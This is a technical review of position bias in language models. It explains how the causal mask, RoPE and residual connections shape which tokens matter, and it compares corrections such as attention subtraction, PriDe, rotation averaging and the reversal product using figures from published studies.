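The causal mask favours early tokens because their information reaches later tokens by more routes. Suppose three tokens each divide their attention evenly among the tokens they can see. After one layer, a third of the last token's state comes from each of the three. In the second layer, the last token again draws evenly on all three, but half of the second token's state now comes from the first. The last token's state is therefore 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%.

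Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that with attention alone, this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains. Position encoding counteracts this by lowering the scores of distant tokens. For an encoding that subtracts m from the score for each token of distance, they estimate that the most influential token after t layers is about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens back after 32 layers and 600 after 64.

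RoPE's effect is much weaker. In its slowest-turning part, which models seem to use most, the angle grows by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The score of a perfectly matching pair is proportional to the cosine of that angle, so it falls by 0.5% at a distance of 1,000 tokens and by 46% at 10,000.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions in small networks trained to find a matching item among eight. In the test, two slots held identical items with different labels, and the researchers swapped which label was correct. When the training data had no position bias, the networks were biased towards the earlier slot, and more layers strengthened this bias. The bias was U-shaped only when the correct item in training was always first or last.

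Wang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view by testing a real model in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024). They gave 20 documents to Llama-3-8B, then blocked attention between the documents but kept RoPE. They attribute the resulting change in accuracy to the causal mask, which mostly favoured distant documents, and the remaining pattern to RoPE, which mostly favoured nearby ones. This separates the two effects only roughly, because blocking attention also stops the model from relating one document to another.

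Both papers therefore agree on the direction of each effect. Their claims about the causes are also compatible, although Wang and colleagues name the mask and the encoding as the only two causes and Wu and colleagues add training data. Token order can affect the model only through the mask and the encoding, because every other operation treats a token the same way regardless of its position, but training determines how strongly the model responds to that order.

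Neither explanation includes residual connections, which add a token's previous state back in after each layer. If the last token in the example keeps half of its state in each layer and takes half from attention, its shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, which already form a U shape. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The attention-only prediction misplaced the influence by an average of 62% of the input's length. Including residual connections, with their weights measured in each layer, reduced the error to 9%.

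RoPE's role in favouring late tokens is disputed. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found a U shape across token positions in a Qwen2 model with random weights, and the shape was almost identical with and without RoPE. A U shape therefore needs neither training nor RoPE, but RoPE may still matter once a model is trained. The untrained model's late peak was on the very last token, which usually belongs to the question in a document test, so this peak alone can't explain a preference for the last document.

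### Subtracting the attention an uninformative document gets

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tried to remove the effect of the slot from the attention a document receives. They used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and the Nobel Prize style of test from the previous section. For each document, they averaged the attention weights on its tokens over all layers and heads just before the model answered. Documents at the start and end got the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled the order. But the middle slot got more attention when it held the relevant document, so relevance also had an effect.

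Their method assumes that the two effects add up:

attention to document x in slot k = relevance of x + bias of slot k + noise.

They then put the same uninformative document in each slot and measure the attention it receives. Subtracting that from the attention a real document receives in the same slot cancels the slot's bias. The result is the real document's relevance minus the uninformative document's relevance, and since the latter is constant, it doesn't affect the ranking.

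For example, suppose the relevant document is in the middle of three:

| | First slot | Middle slot | Last slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Distractor | Relevant | Distractor |
| Attention to it | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Attention to the uninformative document | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The relevant document has the least attention before the subtraction and the highest score after it.

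Hsieh and colleagues tested this by ranking the documents and checking whether the relevant one, placed in the middle, was in the top three. With 20 documents, raw attention ranked it there 21% of the time, not far above the 15% expected by chance. Corrected attention did so 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a ranking based on how likely the model was to generate the question from each document. Vicuna's attention therefore contained a good deal of information about relevance that the effect of document position had obscured.

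### When slot and content interact

The subtraction can fail if the effects of relevance and position multiply instead of adding. There is reason to expect this, because the model takes the exponential of each score, so if relevance and position each add to the score, their effects on the weight multiply. Suppose a distractor in the first slot gets 1.2 times the attention the uninformative document gets there, and the relevant document in the middle gets 1.5 times. With the numbers in the table, their attention is 8 × 1.2 = 9.6 and 2 × 1.5 = 3. Subtraction leaves 1.6 for the distractor and 1.0 for the relevant document, which wrongly ranks the distractor higher. Division gives 1.2 and 1.5, which ranks them correctly.

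Division also fails if relevance has less effect in some slots than in others. If the relevant document gets 1.5 times the uninformative document's attention in the first slot but only 1.1 times in the middle, it will rank below the distractor there. The experimenter can't detect this problem with the uninformative document alone, which shows only how a slot affects irrelevant text, so real documents also have to be moved from slot to slot.

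Hsieh and colleagues did this with 100 questions. When one document got more attention in slot k than in slot l, another document did too in 83% of comparisons. When one document got more attention than another in slot k, it also got more in slot l in 72% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50% for both. Changing slots therefore reversed which of two documents got more attention over a quarter of the time, although many of those pairs were probably distractors of similar relevance.

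They also tested the additive formula by checking whether the difference between two documents' attention in one slot predicted the difference in another. The rank correlation was 0.76. The same test with logarithms, which corresponds to a multiplicative formula, gave 0.75, so the data don't favour either formula. Rank correlation is also a weak test of addition because it compares only the order of the differences, not their size. If every difference were ten times smaller in the middle than in the first slot, the correlation between those two slots would still be 1, but subtracting the position effect would badly underrate documents in the middle.

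### One positional profile for a model

Measuring an uninformative document in every slot takes an extra run per slot. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead estimated each model's position preference once, from about 400 sample inputs. They averaged the attention from the question to each document slot, using only the model's first attention layer, where they found position mattered most. Differences in relevance should average out over the sample if relevant documents are equally common in every slot.

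Placing the documents a search system ranked highest in the positions that receive the most attention gave an average accuracy of 44.7% across ten models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. A random order gave 42.6%, and placing the best match last gave 43.6%. On a second dataset, the attention-based order beat placing the best match last by only 0.2 points.

Their most informative experiment removed the punctuation, capital letters and markers such as "Document [1]" that separated the documents. The U shape disappeared, even though the documents stayed in the same order. The profile therefore depends on the input's formatting as well as each document's position, and a profile measured with one format may not apply to another. Removing punctuation also makes text harder to read, so the experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

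### Sorting documents by corrected attention

If correcting attention for position recovers relevance, one corrected measurement should be enough to put the documents in the best order. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, with experiments that an automated research system designed and ran. They started from attention sorting, a 2023 method by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer that moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the input, measures attention again, and repeats. Tang and colleagues suspected that the repeats were needed only because position distorts the first measurement.

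Their correction does not need an uninformative document. Each input had about 28,000 tokens and only one relevant document, so nearly all the documents were distractors. They left out the documents that received the most attention and averaged the attention on the rest at each position to estimate the position bias. They then either subtracted this estimate from each document's attention or divided the attention by it.

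| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort by raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort by corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts by raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, one ordinary sort already put the relevant document almost at the end, which left little to correct. For the second model, which strongly favours late text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. The researchers chose the correction's settings on the same 600 examples they report, which should have improved this result.

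An interaction between slot and content could explain this. If the model barely distinguishes a relevant document from a distractor when both are far from the end, correcting for the slot can't recover the difference from that one measurement. A first sort may move the relevant document a little closer to the end, where the difference is clearer in the next measurement. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a better estimate of the bias might also have improved the result.

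### Positional profiles layer by layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured contributions to the model's prediction instead of attention weights. They had GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B predict the next word from the previous ten. They moved this window through each text one word at a time, so every counted word appeared once in every position, as every option does under rotation. For each layer, they calculated how much the state at each position contributed to the prediction as the input changed gradually from blank to the real text.

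The last two of the ten positions contributed about 30% to 40% of the total in the early layers, compared with 20% if all positions contributed equally. Their share grew with depth until the last word accounted for almost all of the total. The first two positions had a larger share in the early layers than in later ones, with over 25% in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo.

These profiles were nearly the same for eight ordinary texts and for one story with its words in random order, with correlations above 0.99. Neighbouring words in ordinary text belong together, which gives a model good reason to rely on the most recent ones. Scrambling controls for this by breaking those links while keeping the same words. If grammar or meaning had produced the profiles, scrambling should have changed them.

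A correlation this high can hide differences between profiles, because one large peak dominates it. Suppose the last word has 70% of the total in two profiles. The first word has 6% in one and 2% in the other, and the remaining words share the rest evenly. The correlation is still 0.998. The result is therefore strong evidence that the peak at the end remains after scrambling, but weaker evidence about the smaller preference for early words.

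Recency grows with depth and the contribution from the first positions fades, but this doesn't mean that the model has ignored the first words. A model computes the next word from the last token's state in the final layer, so no other position can contribute there. Earlier layers have already copied information from other words into that state. This also helps to reconcile the study with *Attention Basin*, where position mattered most in the first layer. Yi and colleagues measured where the question's attention goes, while Rahimi and colleagues measured where the information behind a prediction is held.

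Content still made some difference. Content words, such as nouns and verbs, contributed relatively more from early positions, while function words, such as "the" and "of", contributed relatively more from late ones. A single position profile for all words is therefore an approximation here too.

The scrambled text can't show how position affects question answering, because it contains no question and no passage with the answer. Like a null prompt, it shows what a model does when content gives little guidance. Only tests with relevant documents can show whether relevance outweighs a poor position. The inputs were also very short, although a check with 50-word windows gave similar profiles, with a clearer dip in the middle.

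### Whether attention shows what caused an answer

A token with a high attention weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect. Its contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so a weight of 0.6 on a value close to zero can matter less than a weight of 0.1 on a large one. Later layers can also cancel what an earlier layer added. Rahimi and colleagues used another measure because they consider raw weights unreliable measures of contribution, citing two studies from 2019.

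Hsieh and colleagues found that attention and answers are at least related. For questions that Vicuna got wrong when the relevant document was in the middle, they identified the document whose wording was most similar to Vicuna's answer. In 74% of cases, that document was in the half that got the most attention. This doesn't show that attention caused the answers, since a favoured position might separately increase a document's attention and its influence on the answer. Yi and colleagues found that models answered better when the documents were ordered so that the relevant ones got the most attention, but this doesn't establish a cause either, because changing the order changes more than the attention.

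An intervention can settle this by changing the attention weights without moving the documents. Hsieh and colleagues changed them in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, giving more attention to documents with higher corrected scores while keeping the total the same. They also tested Tulu-2-7B and used SynthWiki, a set of questions about invented people, which no model can answer from memory. The table shows accuracy with 20 documents before and after the change.

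| Test and model | Relevant document 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4% | 47.3 → 56.2% | 50.7 → 51.8% |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2% | 35.3 → 43.1% | 46.6 → 61.5% |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8% | 43.6 → 51.2% | 60.2 → 68.8% |
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2% | 60.3 → 75.2% | 95.8 → 96.1% |

The text and its order did not change, so the different answers were caused by the change in attention weights. Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points when the relevant document was in the middle, which is good evidence that these models had failed to use some relevant documents because they gave those documents too little attention.

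Positional bias in attention may not explain the whole effect of position. The gap between the best and worst slots remained in all four rows. For Vicuna, it shrank from about 25 points to 15 on NaturalQuestions but grew from 16.6 to 17.6 on SynthWiki. The bias may persist in the first 16 layers, which the researchers left unchanged because changing them made the output unstable, or the additive formula may have removed it only partly.

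Besides removing a bias, the change concentrated attention on the documents that seem most relevant, which could help in any slot. It set each document's share of attention in proportion to e^(corrected score / 0.00005), so a document whose score is only 0.00005 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the attention. On SynthWiki, accuracy rose in all three slots for both models, whereas removing a bias alone should have lowered accuracy in the most favoured slot. Concentrating attention in the same way without first subtracting the slot's bias would show how much of the gain came from the correction.

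Wang and colleagues changed both the attention mask and the position encoding. Their method, PINE, lets every document attend to every other and assigns positions based on how well the documents' content matches instead of their original order. They proved that the original order then can't affect the output. This confirms that order acts through the mask and the encoding, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because PINE changes both.

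PINE's effect on accuracy is less clear. When Llama-3-70B judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems, it was right 87.8% of the time with the better answer first and 80.3% with it second. With PINE, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 points over a test with shuffled order, which scored 78.9%. But a shuffled test should score close to the average of the two orders, 84.1%, and PINE's gain over that average is only 3.6 points. For Llama-3-8B, the same comparison reduces a reported gain of 8.1 points to 0.3. With 10 or 20 documents to search, Llama-3-70B's accuracy with PINE was within 2 points of its average without it. A model can therefore stop depending on order without getting better at finding the relevant document.

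## Removing the measured preference as a check

A model can have a measurable preference that hardly affects its choices. One way to test whether the preference matters is to remove it and see what changes. If a preference for A drives the choices, removing it should move answers away from A and bring accuracy when A is correct closer to accuracy when another letter is correct. Questions that the model already answers the same way in every option order should mostly keep their answers. These results support the measurement only if removing an incorrect preference of the same size works less well.

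### Dividing out an estimated prior

The most direct method divides the probability of each letter by the model's estimated prior for that letter. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives this step of PriDe as

corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its letter / prior for that letter,

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier three-option example, the prior was 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. With the options in the order 2, 3, 1, the letters had probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so the model picked option 2. Dividing by the prior gives 1.00, 0.33 and 2.00, or 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 after rescaling. The answer is now option 1, which the model also picks in the other two orders.

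The correction works perfectly here because the prior comes from the same question. PriDe normally applies an average prior to questions whose priors may differ from it. Suppose the model adds 1.5 points to the log score of A on question P and 0.5 on question Q. Each question has two options, and the correct option's content adds 0.4 points to its log score. The model therefore answers A to both questions in both orders.

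Subtracting the average preference of 1 point leaves a preference of 0.5 points for A on P and 0.5 points for B on Q. Both still outweigh the content, so the model now always answers A to P and B to Q. Accuracy was 100% with the correct option at A and 0% with it at B, and is now 50% at each. The placement range and the positional skew fall to zero, but both questions still flip.

### Averaging over rotations

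Averaging removes a preference without estimating it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, prove this for a preference that adds a fixed amount δ to the probability of whatever stands in a slot. The probabilities in every order must sum to 1, so the δ values sum to zero. Over K rotations, each option gets each δ once, and its average probability is

(1/K) × Σ (p + δ_r) = p + 0 = p, summed over the K slots,

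where p is its probability without the preference. A strong preference can't take this form, though. If slot A added 0.6, an option with a probability of 0.7 would have 1.3 there.

If the preference multiplies the probabilities instead, as PriDe assumes, the experimenter should add up each option's log probabilities over the rotations. The preference then adds the same total to every option, so the ranking depends only on content. In the three-option example, the model's beliefs in the options were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Adding the logarithms and rescaling recovers these values exactly, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11.

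Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, needed such a method for small models they had trained to follow a written set of principles. Each test question offered four actions, only one of which complied with the principles. The models chose the first letter about 95% of the time, even with solved examples or step-by-step reasoning. A model that chooses the first letter this often can't score above 30% over four rotations. With the log probabilities added up, the models with 3 billion parameters scored about 67%, so they were responding substantially to content even though their letter choices didn't show it.

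The method made little difference for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model without this problem. On the same 240 questions, it scored 92.5% with summed log probabilities and 90.8% when it wrote a letter.

### Multiplying an ordering by its reverse

Another method takes less compute because it needs only two orders of the options. The experimenter multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order, and picks the option with the largest product. Sheng-Lun Wei and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Ok and colleagues call it the reversal product.

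Reversing four options exchanges A with D and B with C. If letter i adds b_i to an option's log score, multiplying the two probabilities adds the two log scores, so the option gets

b_i + b_(K−1−i),

with the letters numbered from 0. The table shows the average of these two terms for four kinds of preference.

| Preference | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from front to back | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
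| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A over all the others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

A preference cancels if it has opposite values on A and D, and on B and C. A preference for the outer letters survives in full, because an option at A moves to D, where the preference is equally strong. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D. Rotation would cancel preferences for all four letters, since every option appears at every letter.

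### Two corrections compared

Ok and colleagues applied these corrections to the open models they had run on 12 benchmarks, using only the benchmarks with at least three options per question. They again estimated the priors on a separate 5% of the questions. They corrected the answer in each rotation separately because a single vote over all the rotations would give one answer per question, which would always make the flip rate zero.

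The changes in flip rate and skew below are geometric means over the tests. The third row shows the results of dividing by each letter's average probability instead of PriDe's estimate. "Always wrong" is the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range | Accuracy | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
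| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Average letter probability | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe narrowed the placement range considerably without reducing the flip rate, as in the example of P and Q. Some questions did change, with 3.5% no longer flipping and 2.7% starting to flip. Among the questions that had flipped before, the share of answers on the letter PriDe's prior favoured most fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. Ok and colleagues don't establish why the other flips remained. The priors may differ between questions, the estimates may be inaccurate, or the options may affect one another.

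The reversal product stopped the model's answer from flipping on 15.9% of questions and made it start flipping on only 0.9%. On about two in five of the questions where flipping stopped, the model settled on a wrong option, which is why the share of consistently wrong answers could rise by more than accuracy did. Suppose the model answers one question correctly in three of four rotations and another in only one. If it then always answers the first correctly and always picks the same wrong option on the second, both answers are stable, but average accuracy is still 50%.

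When the model settled on a wrong option, about nine times in ten it was the option the model had already chosen most often across the rotations and their reversals. For about two in five of these questions, the model had already been wrong in every rotation and had only switched between wrong options.

The added stability extended beyond the rotations. In a smaller set of tests run in all 24 orders, 14.6% of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four orders. With the reversal product, the figure was 4.6%.

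### Checks with a wrong prior and a known preference

Dividing by any uneven set of numbers changes how often a model chooses each letter, so a lower skew doesn't by itself show that PriDe measured the right preference. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the correction with the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters.

| Correction | Positional skew | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
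| Estimated prior | −36% | −2% | +0.5 points |
| Same prior, wrong letters | +34% | +7% | −0.6 points |

These figures include tests with two options, so they differ slightly from those above. Weakening the correction by taking the square root of the prior gave smaller changes in the same directions. Skew fell 27% for the right letters and rose 14% for the wrong ones. This is good evidence that the estimated preference influences where the flipping answers fall, but it doesn't show that the preference is the main reason they flip.

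The researchers also added preferences of known shape to the models' scores on MMLU questions. As the algebra predicts, neither a front-to-back preference nor an alternating one changed any answer under the reversal product. A preference for the outer letters remained almost in full, and a preference for A was reduced to the part that A and D share. PriDe largely removed all four preferences after re-estimating the prior. Dividing by the average letter probability removed only part of the preference for the outer letters.

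This check confirms how the corrections handle a preference that someone has added to the output, but it can't show that models' own preferences arise by simple addition. On four-option tests, about half of the standard deviation of the models' own letter preferences remained after pairing A with D and B with C, which helps explain why the reversal product only partly reduced the skew.

### Gains from averaging four orders

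If a strong slot preference is hiding a model's response to content, averaging should help most where the preference is strongest. Compressing Qwen3-0.6B from 16 bits per weight to 4 gave it a much stronger preference for A. Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probabilities over four rotations of the option list. They then did the same with the rotations of the reversed list and counted how often the two averages gave different answers.

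| Model and precision | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged | Answers that differ, one order | Answers that differ, four averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 26.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 66.8% | 34.1% | 18.7% |

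Before rounding, the smaller model gained 5.3 points at full precision and 12.6 at 4 bits. The 3-bit version, which had already lost nearly all its response to content, gained almost nothing.

At 4 bits, accuracy rose with each answer order added, from 35.1% with one to about 40.4% with two, 44.5% with three and 47.8% with four. With only two of the four rotations, each option appears in just two slots, so part of the position preference remains. At full precision, adding the second order accounted for 3.5 points of the 5.3-point gain.

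Cancelling a slot preference may not account for all of the gain. Averaging over orders also partly cancels errors that vary from order to order, even if the model favours no slot. Comparing four rotations with four orders that keep the correct option in the same slot would help separate the two effects.

Averaging log probabilities instead lowered the 4-bit model's figure only from 31.0% to 27.1%, so interactions between slots and options probably remain, as in the 20-option tests described earlier.

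Averaging also helps little when a model's errors don't depend on order. When Khan and L combined Laya's answers over all the orders in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.7%, using about four times the compute.

### Retraining Laya

Retraining can reduce flips by weakening the position preference or by strengthening the response to content until the preference rarely matters. To help show which happened in Laya, the table lists the flip rates from the retraining by Khan and L, along with accuracy and the slot preference among identical options. The slot preference is given as the distance from an even distribution. Retraining used the same examples for all three versions, and also shuffled the options for the parallel-layout version.

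| Version | Flip rate | Accuracy | 3 identical options | 5 identical options | 12 identical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.216 |
| Fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Most of the drop in the flip rate came with the extra examples, which also raised accuracy by 17 points. Shuffled training halved the preference among 12 identical options but didn't reduce it among three or five. The lower flip rate must therefore come largely from a stronger response to content. Small differences between the distances may come only from refitting the score scaling.

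Khan and L credit shuffling with lowering the flip rate from 11.4% to 7.2%, a drop of 4.2 points with an interval of 2.2 to 6.4 points. That interval accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs. Repeated training gave flip rates of 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 9.3% with shuffling (8.5% on average), and 11.4%, 13.8% and 8.6% without it (11.3% on average). One unshuffled run had a lower flip rate than two of the shuffled runs. Shuffling probably helps, but seven runs are too few to say how much.

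The retrained model also became stable on questions it couldn't answer. On 28 Tamil questions with three options, shuffled training cut the flip rate from 89.3% to 10.7%, while accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 39.3%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Another test used a Bengali message reporting a server error when uploading a photo. The released model classified it as billing, technical or other, depending on the order of the options, and was right once. The retrained model classified it as billing every time.

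### Equal scores, different changes

Ok and colleagues found that PriDe and the reversal product both reduced RStd from 6.4 points to 3.6, but only the reversal product greatly lowered the flip rate, which is how often answers change with the order. Someone who looked only at RStd would have judged the two methods equally good, while someone who looked only at the flip rate would have thought PriDe did nothing.

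Hanna and Feng found the same pattern when they changed the prompt. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and made that accuracy almost equal across positions, cutting RStd from 5.6 points to 0.8. But its flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%, so more than half of its answers still depended on the order of the options.

They also had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer without seeing the options, then asked a language model to match that answer to one of them. The flip rate fell by 7.6 points and RStd by 1.6, but accuracy didn't change significantly. When a program did the matching by comparing the wording, the order of the options couldn't affect the result, so the flip rate was necessarily zero, but accuracy fell sharply for all four models tested.

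## Comparing results across models

The same position preference can be harder to detect in a more accurate model. Model Y from the first section answers 40% of the questions correctly wherever the correct answer appears and picks A on the rest, so moving every correct answer from A to D lowers its accuracy by 60 percentage points. The same change lowers accuracy by only 2 points for a model that answers 98% correctly wherever the correct answer appears and also picks A on the rest.

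### Accuracy as a confounder

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested how much ceiling effects limit the measurement of position bias. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 answered questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in all 24 orders, 24,000 calls in total. Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on MMLU, and Tamba argues that detecting no bias there means it can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

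The number of calls helps to explain the upper limit of 95% accuracy. Divided among four models, five subjects and 24 orders, the calls cover 50 questions per subject, so each model gives 1,200 answers in each subject. At 98% accuracy, 24 of these are wrong. If all 24 wrong answers were A, the model would choose A 27% of the time instead of 25%, which a chi-squared test can't distinguish from chance. With 2,000 questions, the same 27% would be clear evidence of a preference. The limit therefore depends on the size of the test, and a larger test can detect a preference in a more accurate model.

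Tamba's lower limit of 60% accuracy is less general. Tamba found that below it, a broad effect of processing load obscured the differences between subjects. But a strong preference is easy to detect even in a weak model. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B chose A 78% of the time and was only 35% accurate.

Harder questions give an accurate model more chances to show a position preference. *Reliability without Validity* compares judges on MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B flipped less often than GLM-5 on MT-Bench (7.7% against 9.6%) but more often on JudgeBench (25.3% against 22.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates. The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty,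 so these changes don't isolate its effect, but they show that the order of judges by flip rate can change from one benchmark to another. Some tests are hard enough for even the strongest models, such as the altered experiment designs in *Tampered ML*, on which Claude Opus 5 changed at least 16% of its choices.

An experimenter can also compare the models at similar accuracy. The stronger model needs harder questions to match the weaker one's accuracy, so the two question sets may differ in subject or style. Reporting this comparison alongside one on shared questions shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison.

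The harder set should be chosen using separate runs or models outside the comparison. If it contained only the questions a model got wrong in the original order, that model's accuracy in that order would be zero by construction, so any other order could only look better. Choosing questions that are sensitive to order in one model doesn't work well either, because another model may not be sensitive to the same ones. Khan and colleagues calculated how often each question's answer changed in Qwen3-0.6B and in Qwen3-1.7B, and the correlation between the two models was only 0.27.

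### Do larger models have less position bias?

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias. They moved the correct answer from A to D for every question and measured the placement range of eight models. These run from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and also include GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. The first four columns show the English results. The tests in other languages used step-by-step prompts without examples. All figures are in percentage points.

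| Model | Direct answer | Direct, 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
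| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The smallest model usually has one of the largest ranges, but the rest of the table doesn't fit the claim about size well. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the range of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B has the smallest average range of the eight models across the four English prompts, at 3.8 points. For the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and range without examples is −0.36 with direct answers and −0.85 with step-by-step reasoning. Even the second correlation doesn't show that larger models have a weaker position preference, because they also tend to be more accurate, which limits how large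 their ranges can be.

The evidence on reasoning is stronger. Without examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average English range from 8.0 to 3.5 points. It narrowed the range in six models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's. With five examples, it narrowed the range in every model except GPT-5.2, whose range rose from 2.2 to 8.1. Li and colleagues also call models that reason at length before answering "almost immune". However, they tested only the two DeepSeek models in that mode, and DeepSeek-V4 had little position effect to remove, so the claim rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3.2.

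How models compare can depend on the language and the prompt. In English, with direct answers, GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 points and Qwen3-1.7B had 15.3. In Chinese, with step-by-step prompts, the two were about equal, at 20.8 and 19.5, while Qwen3-32B had only 2.6. Li and colleagues don't explain GPT-5.2's larger range in the second condition. It could come from a real position preference, or from the scoring program misreading replies when the answer was at a particular letter. Reading the replies would show which.

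Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, particularly outside English. The English test had about 14,000 questions, while the tests in other languages had 1,425. If 10% of results differ between two positions, chance alone produces a range above 0.7 points in 5% of English tests and above 2.2 points in 5% of the others. DeepSeek-V4's ranges of 1.6 to 3.4 points in the four other languages are therefore close to what a model without a preference could produce, but GPT-5.2's range of 20.8 points is far larger.

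### Few changed answers on a law school test

Results on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, seem to show even more clearly that option order has little effect on strong models' answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past tests, once in the original order and once with the five options shuffled. Accuracy barely changed for any model. Ku reports that the frontier models' answers changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions and the small models' on 25% to 30%, and concludes that the small models' answers varied at random rather than by position.

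These percentages count only the questions on which a model was right in one order and wrong in the other. They exclude switches from one wrong option to another, which can happen far more often in a model that is wrong on 43% of questions than in one that is wrong on 1%. The last column of the table, calculated from Ku's figures, gives the number of questions that a model answered wrongly in the original order and correctly after the shuffle.

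| Model | Accuracy, original order | Right in only one order | Original errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 0.7% | 3 of about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 1.1% | 6 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 2.4% | 11 of 24 |
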